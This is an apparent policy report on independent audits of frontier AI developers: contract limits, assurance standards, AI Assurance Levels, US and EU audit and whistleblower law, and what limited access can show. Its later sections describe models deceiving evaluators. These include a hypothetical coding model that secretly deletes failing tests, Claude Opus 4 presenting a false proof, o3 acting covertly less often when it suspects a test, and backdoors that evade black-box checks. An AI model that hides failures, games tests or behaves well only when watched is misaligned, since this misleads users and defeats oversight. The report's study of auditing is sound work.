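| Apollo sees "flagged behaviors" from internal use | Similar to agreed-upon procedures if Apollo only reports what the flags contain | A count of flagged incidents is a fact, not a conclusion about all internal use |

The restriction to certain models and periods can be harmless or serious, depending on how Apollo words its report. Apollo's conclusion about internal use would match its evidence if it wrote only that it found no attempts at subversion by the agreed models in the agreed months. An assurance practitioner would also ask why OpenAI and Apollo chose these models, and whether the others had behaved worse.

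OpenAI's right to withhold information is a clearer case of a scope limitation. OpenAI has agreed not to use the right merely because the information is unfavourable. But under ISA 705, an auditor may have to qualify or disclaim an opinion even if evidence is missing for an honest reason, or for one beyond the company's control, such as the destruction of its records or their seizure by a government. If managers imposed the limit, the auditor must also ask them to lift it, tell the board, and consider whether the refusal raises the risk of fraud. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes something similar to telling the board, since Transluce can take a dispute about access to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

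The rule on staff interviews conflicts most directly with financial auditing, because an auditor of accounts could not let the company choose the interviewees. ISAE 3000 would give Apollo more discretion. If training records showed clearly how OpenAI scored dishonest answers, Apollo might not need to interview the engineer who designed the scoring. If the records were ambiguous and OpenAI refused the interview, Apollo would have to qualify its conclusion or give none.

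The attestation rule resembles the written representations that practitioners normally request in assurance work, but it has a different effect. Written representations are formal statements from a company, for example that it has provided all the relevant information. They support other evidence, and practitioners have to check them against everything else they know, including what people have told them. If a company refuses to give one, the practitioner reconsiders how far to trust it. At OpenAI, the company's statement can also determine whether readers learn what an employee said.

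Suppose an engineer convinces Apollo that one of the claims is false, but Apollo cannot find the record that would prove it, and OpenAI will not attest to her account. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. An ISAE 3000 practitioner who was aware that the claim was materially wrong would have to describe the error, even if a scope limitation also affected the conclusion. The practitioner would first look for evidence to corroborate the engineer's account, so the practitioner and Apollo might often write similar reports. Their reports would differ when the testimony was strong and the company held the only record.

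Some redaction is compatible with these standards, since an auditor's report does not reproduce the invoices and bank letters behind it. Readers need the conclusion, the criteria, a summary of the work and the reasons for any exception. Apollo's right to explain how redactions and refusals affected its findings would meet much of this need. A redaction would be unacceptable if it removed the reason for a qualification, because readers could not tell how serious the gap was.

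The announced terms do not make the whole pilot an agreed-upon procedures engagement, because OpenAI and Apollo agreed on claims rather than a fixed list of tests, and Apollo intends to reach conclusions. But for internal use, the evidence may support only a factual report. Apollo could state how many flagged records it read and how many showed an attempt at subversion, and leave the broader claim open. ISAE 3000 would allow Apollo to reach separate conclusions on the four claims, with more assurance about some than others.

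### Where the comparison breaks down

Accountants can call an error material because they have detailed rules for what the accounts should show and long practice in applying them. AI evaluators have no such settled criteria. The invented model deletes a test in about one long job in fifty. That could make the statement "Our models report failed tests honestly" slightly wrong or completely wrong, depending on who uses the software and for what. The same rate might be a nuisance in a computer game but intolerable in a program that controls insulin pumps. Without an agreed threshold, two competent evaluators could examine the same logs and reach different opinions, one qualified and the other adverse.

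AI evaluation also has no licensed profession. A company's financial auditor belongs to a firm with quality controls, follows an ethics code and can lose the right to practise. These safeguards are largely why readers accept an audit opinion without seeing the evidence. Without them, redaction is harder to accept from an AI evaluator. Brundage and colleagues called the standards for cooperation between AI developers and evaluators "nascent" in January 2026. They propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies in the United States.

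The duty to refuse a limited audit works because many companies cannot do without an audit. In Australia, for example, company law requires officers to give the auditor access, and AUASB's *ASA 210* warns that a restriction imposed by managers may breach that law. If an AI evaluator refuses a contract, the developer may be free to release its model without outside examination or to approach a less demanding evaluator. If METR had insisted on an auditor's terms in 2023, the public might have learned less about GPT-4. An evaluator can reasonably accept a limit that an accountant would reject, as long as the report's title and conclusion claim no more than the evidence supports.

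Under ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard, a practitioner may accept documents as genuine unless there is a reason to doubt them. This rule is too lenient for evaluations of AI agents. An agent writes many of the records that an evaluator later reads, and METR found agents disguising commands in the Hugging Face investigation, so the evaluator has a reason for doubt from the start. The standard is more useful where it warns that discussing detailed test procedures with the company can make them too predictable. That danger is greater when the company can train the system being tested.

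Financial accounts also describe a period that has ended, while a developer can change a model's tools or safeguards at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when any of those assumptions no longer holds.

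### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade AI audits on their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) instead of applying accountants' categories directly. Each level includes the access of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with reasoning traces and the option to switch off safety filters; some non-public information and written statements from the company | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
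| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some internal model information; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents; staff interviews across several departments | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, detailed logs and records of computing power; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
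| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

The levels also differ in how much the auditor must trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor relies on the company's statements about how it trained the model. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and uses statistical signatures to check that the model being audited is the one customers get. Audits at both levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to rule out any deception serious enough to matter, which the paper calls "treaty-grade" confirmation.

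Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate condition for AI auditing in general. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors would also set their own measures and criteria, and could widen the scope of an audit when a new problem appeared. Nothing in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo suggests that Apollo could widen the scope in this way.

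The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Apollo's pilot seems to fall between the two. Its four-month length and access to training results fit AAL-2, but the announced terms do not include records of decisions, information about past incidents or interviews across departments. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 because METR can search internal systems and examine incidents and company practices. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic excludes three kinds of material, whereas AAL-3 auditors could examine any area of concern.

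The name of the lowest level, AAL-1, can mislead because "limited assurance" has a stricter meaning in ISAE 3000. Under that standard, an accountant giving limited assurance must still expect to get enough evidence for a meaningful conclusion on a stated claim, and must refuse contracts that make such a conclusion impossible. AAL-1 describes a typical package of time and access, and whether that is enough depends on the claim. A few weeks of queries might establish whether a model can write working malware, but could not establish whether the company's agents had misbehaved in-house over the past year.

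An auditor who overlooks this risks what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", in which a true finding about one part of a company leads people to a false conclusion about the whole. One form is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. ISAE 3000 describes the same danger in its example of environmental programmes.

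The invented company shows what each level might add. An AAL-1 auditor could query the public coding model for three weeks, never see a deletion and receive a written statement that training had gone normally. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for records of past incidents and interview engineers, and would have a fair chance of learning what the engineers had noticed in July. If the company had left the deletions out of its incident records, an AAL-3 auditor who suspected this could check the in-house version's logs. If the company had altered those logs as well, an auditor might need AAL-4 access.

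## Which limits does the law forbid or override?

In both the United States and the EU, a developer and an outside evaluator may agree to almost any scope and confidentiality terms. Courts generally enforce these terms, including requirements for written approval before publication, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. An evaluator who published without approval could be sued for breach of contract and, if the report contained trade secrets, for misusing them.

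A contract cannot take away certain rights that the law gives to regulators, auditors or whistleblowers. Most of these rights are recent in AI law, and some will not take effect until 2028 or 2029.

### The EU's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as GPT and Claude, when a company's documents do not settle whether it is complying with the Act. The Commission may also investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

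The Commission sets the scope of such an evaluation, and no contract between a developer and an evaluator can narrow it. In the hypothetical case of the coding model that deletes failing tests, the Commission could examine the version on sale in the EU. Its power over a version the company uses only in-house is less clear, because the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. Evaluators such as METR can use this power only if the Commission appoints them. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings, and its officials and experts must protect trade secrets.

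The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the evaluators whom developers choose. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, as well as testing the models themselves. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

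The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that don't must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The promise of adequate access therefore carries some legal weight, though the developer still picks the evaluator and negotiates the details. The Code also leaves existing confidentiality agreements in place. Signatories pass evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office only as far as those agreements allow.

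### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already has much stricter audit rules for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), they must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The law sets the audit's scope, which covers whether the company has met its duties under the Act and any codes of conduct it has joined. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. It must not hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit.

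The DSA allows confidentiality as long as it does not interfere with the audit. An auditor who cannot examine something must explain why in the report. The audited company may remove confidential information from the public version, but it must send regulators the full report with its reasons for the removals. A DSA auditor would have grounds to object to several terms in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, such as the one that lets OpenAI choose which employees Apollo may interview.

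The audit rules in Article 37 of the DSA do not cover AI models as such. An audit of a social network might include an AI feature that recommends posts, but a company that only sells a coding model has no duties under Article 37. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the DSA's audits as part of a wider shift: governments no longer accept a company's own account of its safety practices. Illinois has now extended this approach to AI developers.

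### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes Illinois as the only state that requires an independent audit of large AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, MeriTalk reports, but the audits start a year later. They apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million and whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

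Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the main questions an audit must answer. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety section, which requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. None of OpenAI's four November assessments includes a check of this kind.

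The developer still has some influence over the scope because it writes the framework. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the risks of using models in-house, but leaves most of the detail to the developer. In the invented case, if the developer had written that staff would investigate any sign of a model deceiving its users, the auditor could ask what happened after engineers noticed the deletions in July. If it had written only that it "considers reports of unexpected behaviour", the auditor would have much less to check.

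The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The law does not expressly mention staff or computer systems. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews to meet generally accepted auditing standards, which the law requires it to follow, but a developer might dispute this. The developer may also impose security rules, such as banning copies or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. It may also restrict note-taking, which could seriously slow an auditor who has to compare thousands of command logs.

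A developer cannot use an approval right to suppress the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. However, the developer must keep a full copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court might still obtain it.

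The law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but it does not define the term. Anthropic's joint business with Accenture might disqualify Accenture's Faculty from auditing Anthropic under the law if the term includes shared revenue, but perhaps not if it means only ownership. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

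### California regulates the auditors

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. New York does not require independent audits either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which a state agency designates qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author. The agency has until the start of 2028 to publish its criteria. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives designated auditors no right of access and leaves the scope of each audit to the contract. The auditors must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding or governance, but the law does not require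 them to publish their findings on a particular company.

SB 813 could still affect contracts. When the agency decides whether to designate an auditor, it must consider whether the auditor is free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations". A contract that let the developer rewrite an auditor's conclusions would count against the auditor. A right to approve publication would less clearly count, since an auditor can reach a conclusion freely and then be unable to publish it. Developers have some reason to choose a designated auditor, because if someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

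AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029. Its final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably exclude METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete and most of Apollo's work on whether models subvert their controls.

For the audits it covers, AB 1405 requires the auditor to report anything within the scope that went unexamined and any material gaps in evidence or access. A company could not waive this requirement by contract. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and the law does not require either to publish it. If the invented company withheld the logs of every long job, the auditor would have to report the gap, but customers might never learn of it.

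### The pending federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

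The bill has two levels of audit. Large developers would need an annual check of whether they follow their own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, so following a weak framework would not be enough to pass.

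However, the test of adequacy is vague. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether precautions meet that test. The bill partly addresses this by requiring each verifier to submit its proposed methods to the Commerce Department before it can get a licence.

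Both kinds of auditor would have a right to see staff and systems as well as documents. A developer could impose only reasonable security and confidentiality rules on the licensed verifiers, and those rules would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on scope, access or information. In the invented case, the verifier could insist on interviewing the engineer who saw the deletions if the model's behaviour had some bearing on catastrophic risk. If the company refused without a good reason, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

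The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before the government saw them. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had opted in, could ask the department to review a redaction they thought too broad. The department could read the full report to decide. Evaluators working under the current contracts have no comparable appeal to the government.

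The bill might also weaken state law. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Illinois already allows a developer to follow a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule requires audits that are at least as strict.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal safety controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

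The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory would not break any law by showing its auditor only one training run. Following the accord would not count as a substitute for the Illinois audit, since the state accepts only federal rules that require an audit. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord could still be liable under ordinary consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive statements.

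### The rules compared

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who sets the scope | Access the evaluator can demand | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The Commission | The model, including source code | No duty to publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer, within the Code's categories of risk | "Adequate" access, information and time | No general right to the evaluator's report |
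| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force, for very large platforms and search engines | The law | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | The report without confidential information |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; audits from 2028 | The law, but the developer writes its own framework | All materials reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Passed; criteria due by January 2028 | The contract | None | Nothing about individual audits |
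| California AB 1405 | Passed; registration from 2029 | The contract | None | Nothing; the report goes to the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House in September | The law, with methods that the Commerce Department reviews for very large developers | Records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No legal rule | None by law | No legal duty to publish |

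### When whistleblowers can ignore a confidentiality clause

Whistleblower law can override a confidentiality clause even where nobody has a right to an audit. But such law usually protects only certain people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients.

From 2027, Illinois will forbid developers from using contracts to stop "covered employees" from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's AI law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

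The engineer in the invented case might therefore have no protection if she spoke to Apollo. Her job might not make her a covered employee, and a model that deletes one test in fifty does not obviously threaten a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. She would have a better case if the company promised an investigation in its framework and never carried it out, because failing to follow the framework violates the law. Even then, she would be protected only if she reported the violation to the authorities or to someone with the right role in the company. The Illinois law would probably not override Apollo's duty to tell OpenAI before talking with an unapproved employee.

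California's SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers signed in September 2025, protects a similar group and does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures either. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, reported that the law would force major AI companies to protect whistleblowers. The law may not help an employee dismissed for talking to outside evaluators, though other employment laws might.

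Illinois and California differ in what employees can do after reporting a concern. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting system, with monthly updates to the person who reported. But its AI law does not let individuals sue, and its civil penalties don't cover retaliation, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

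These laws do less to protect the evaluators' own staff. The Illinois definition of a covered employee does not specify the employer, so someone at METR who assesses such risks might claim protection. But the rest of the section deals with notices in the developer's workplace and internal reports to the developer, which suggests that legislators had the developer's staff in mind. AB 1405 will protect employees of registered auditors only when they report that the auditor has broken its own rules.

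Two older US federal rules protect outsiders too. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects any individual from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not necessarily prevent a claim for breach of contract. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. An evaluator could rely on that rule if it had evidence that a company had lied to investors about its models.

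EU law protects the widest group, including contractors and the people who work for them as well as employees. Its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Evaluators who learned of a breach through their work could report it to the authorities despite a confidentiality clause. They could disclose it publicly only in limited cases, such as when the authorities had not taken appropriate action or the public faced an imminent danger. The confidentiality clause would normally still apply to a worrying finding that did not involve a breach of EU law.

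### Researchers without an agreement

Most people who test AI models buy ordinary access and accept the terms of service without negotiating with the developer. An independent researcher could run the invented coding model on a thousand long jobs, count the deletions and publish the rate without asking for approval, but the company could close the researcher's account before the jobs were finished.

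Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected third-party research. Their terms often prohibited tests that safety researchers need, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. A suspension is quick and takes a company little effort, but it can end a study, so a researcher whose project depends on one model may avoid questions that could lead to one.

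Researchers also face a legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or beyond what one's authorisation allows. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. After that ruling, breaking the terms of service is unlikely to be a federal crime in itself. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a weaker position, because the company has withdrawn its permission.

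The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it should not prosecute good-faith security research. That policy covers research into security flaws, and a model's misreporting of its own work may not count as one. The policy also does not prevent the developer from suing researchers.

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that a model's safeguards are such a measure. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the real obstacles seemed to be account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not have removed. The decision left researchers without clear protection, although the office's reasoning suggests that Section 1201 threatens them less than losing their accounts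 does.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that called for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test a system in good faith. A related paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, splits the promise into a legal part, not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, and a technical part, not to close their accounts for the same work.

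Developers reasonably worry about the technical part, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can claim to be doing research and may send the model requests very similar to a real researcher's. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions. Either would take some of the decision away from the company whose product is being tested.

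A safe harbour would let researchers choose the question and publish the answer, and the company would have no say over who the researchers are. It would not give them any new access. They still could not read the company's internal command logs or query an unreleased version, so in the invented case they might find the deletions but not learn that engineers had known since July.

Some developers now offer part of this protection. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models and to versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators, provided the evaluators avoid certain harms and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is much better for evaluators than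 an open-ended approval right, but it applies only to evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria.

Companies also pay bounties to outsiders who find particular flaws. Some of these schemes restrict publication as tightly as an evaluator's contract would. In 2025, OpenAI offered rewards to people who could get past its safeguards on biological questions, but it required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

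## What can a limited audit establish about a model's behaviour and self-reports?

An evaluator can show that a model deceives people by finding one clear case. Showing that it does not is much harder, because the evaluator has to rule out deception in every situation that matters, including those nobody thought to test. Limits on access therefore weaken findings that a model is not deceptive more than findings that it is.

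### What each kind of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time. These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, evaluators can query the model, read its reasoning traces, switch off its safety filters, and try earlier checkpoints and a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also get some basic facts about training and at least 20 working days. The second level adds word probabilities, fine-tuning, and more detail about the company's own tests. The third gives access to the model's internals and a detailed breakdown of its training data. Charnock and colleagues consider the second level clearly feasible for companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

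The Access Levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a single success, such as writing working malware, can show that a model has the capability. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is honest also needs other material, especially logs of its use inside the company and the scores it received in training, and the Access Levels list neither.

By prompting a model and reading its answers, an evaluator can see what it does in the situations the evaluator thinks to test. This can expose a lie if the evaluator knows the truth, for instance because they planted a failing test. But Charnock and colleagues warn that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

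Reasoning traces can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes an example in which the model was asked to prove a theorem. The model worked out in its reasoning that the theorem was false and considered saying so in a comment. It then wrote that the user might not like comments, and gave a plausible-looking proof. Someone who saw only the proof might have taken it for an honest mistake. A trace with no such passage is weaker evidence, because something the model never wrote down can still affect its answer.

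Earlier checkpoints can show when a behaviour began, but an evaluator needs the training data and the scores the model received in training to find out what caused it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. A single experiment cannot separate the effect of access from the skill of the teams, but the training data is an obvious place to look for the origin of an objective.

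A model's internals may reveal things its output does not. A neural network processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next, and researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany lying. Safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad aim without removing the pattern behind it, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). But a pattern that accompanied lies in one experiment may mean something else in another.

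Only logs of real use show what a model did in ordinary work. To find out whether a company's in-house coding model misled engineers in July, for example, an evaluator would need to read the logs from July. Even a perfect understanding of the model's internals would show only what it was likely to do.

### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much deeper access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied three resources: how deep the probe's access to the model was, how many of the model's responses it had, and how large it was. They compared every combination on three tasks.

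In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this task, with biases of different sizes. More responses or a larger probe reduced the average error by up to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by at most 0.03. This is unsurprising, because the bias is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs and can be estimated from those outputs alone.

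In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many answers it had. With access to the model's internals, it did considerably better. An evaluator who suspects a company of passing off false responses as the model's own therefore needs more than the responses, at least if the company chooses the false ones carefully, as the simulated developer did.

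The third task is the closest to an honesty audit. It used existing transcripts from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether simple statements were true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

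The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With the layer closest to the output, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A company that worries about its secrets might therefore be able to give auditors one layer and withhold the rest without making this kind of audit much less accurate.

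The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. The Llama and Mistral probes fell to about chance on one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise signs of the instruction to lie. This is a serious problem for audits, because nobody instructs the invented coding model to hide its deletions, and an evaluator would have no labelled examples to train probes on.

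Even a detector that works well raises many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and the coding model lies in one in fifty of its closing messages. In 10,000 messages, the detector would flag 190 lies and 490 honest replies. The evaluator would still need the command logs to tell them apart.

The paper's method assumes that researchers, unlike a real auditor, have full access and know the right answers. The results are a minimum, since better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources. The researchers did not vary access to weights, training data or company logs, and they used a benchmark rather than real work for the lie task. The value of access also differed between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma would give an auditor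 of Mistral too little access.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. According to Charnock and colleagues, however, different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes for each other. These conclusions are mostly compatible. A large number of responses can replace access to internals when the question is about average outputs, but it cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from all the evaluator's prompts. In the lie task, extra transcripts did not on average make up for the missing internals either. A contract should therefore set access separately for each question.

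### One model in one period

Suppose an evaluator gives the public coding model 1,000 long jobs and finds no deleted tests. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is under about 0.3%. But if customers run a million similar jobs a month, the model could still delete tests in nearly 3,000 of them.

That calculation also assumes that the test jobs are a fair sample of real ones. In Diep (2025), 16 open-weight models played human professionals in 19,200 trials, and they admitted to being an AI 30.8% of the time in one role and 3.5% in another. An evaluator who tested only the first role and applied the result to the second would have overestimated the rate almost ninefold. Because the rate depends so heavily on the role, it is a poor guide to a model's behaviour outside that role, although Diep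 treats such admissions as an indicator of wider honesty.

The clean result also does not cover the in-house version, or the public version after the company changes its tools. It therefore does not support the general claim "This model does not deceive", which would also cover versions, situations and months that nobody examined.

### Models that recognise a test

The sample can mislead auditors even if the test tasks look just like real ones. A model may notice small signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

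Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 to measure how suspecting a test affects its behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two parts started from different base rates, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare, but in both, o3 acted covertly less often when the passages were present. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour would be. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run it.

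Reasoning traces do not reveal all of a model's awareness that it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic searched the internals of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases where the model did not mention it. The model mentioned a test in only 0.8% of cases. The higher figure depends on tools that may misread internal patterns, and Anthropic was measuring its own model. But when Anthropic suppressed the relevant patterns in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the patterns affect what the models do.

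A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being evaluated. Suppose the coding model deletes a test in one out of fifty long jobs when it has no such suspicion, but never when it does, and that it becomes suspicious in 80% of the evaluator's jobs. The evaluator would see a deletion in only one job out of 250 on average. The chance of seeing none in a hundred jobs would be 67%, compared with 13% if the model never became suspicious.

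Apollo Research says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested materially affects the results of every black-box test. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it wants deeper access for its own work, and one experiment on o3 does not show how large the effect is in other models. But an evaluator without deeper access cannot measure the effect, and so cannot dismiss it. Apollo asks companies to give outside evaluators any controls the companies use to reduce this awareness in their own tests.

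### Why a model's own word is weak evidence

Companies train models on how to talk about themselves, so a model may say "I have no hidden aims" because training rewarded that sentence. Robert Long runs Eleos AI Research, which studies whether things could go well or badly for AI systems. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies have deliberately shaped what their models say about themselves, through both training and standing instructions.

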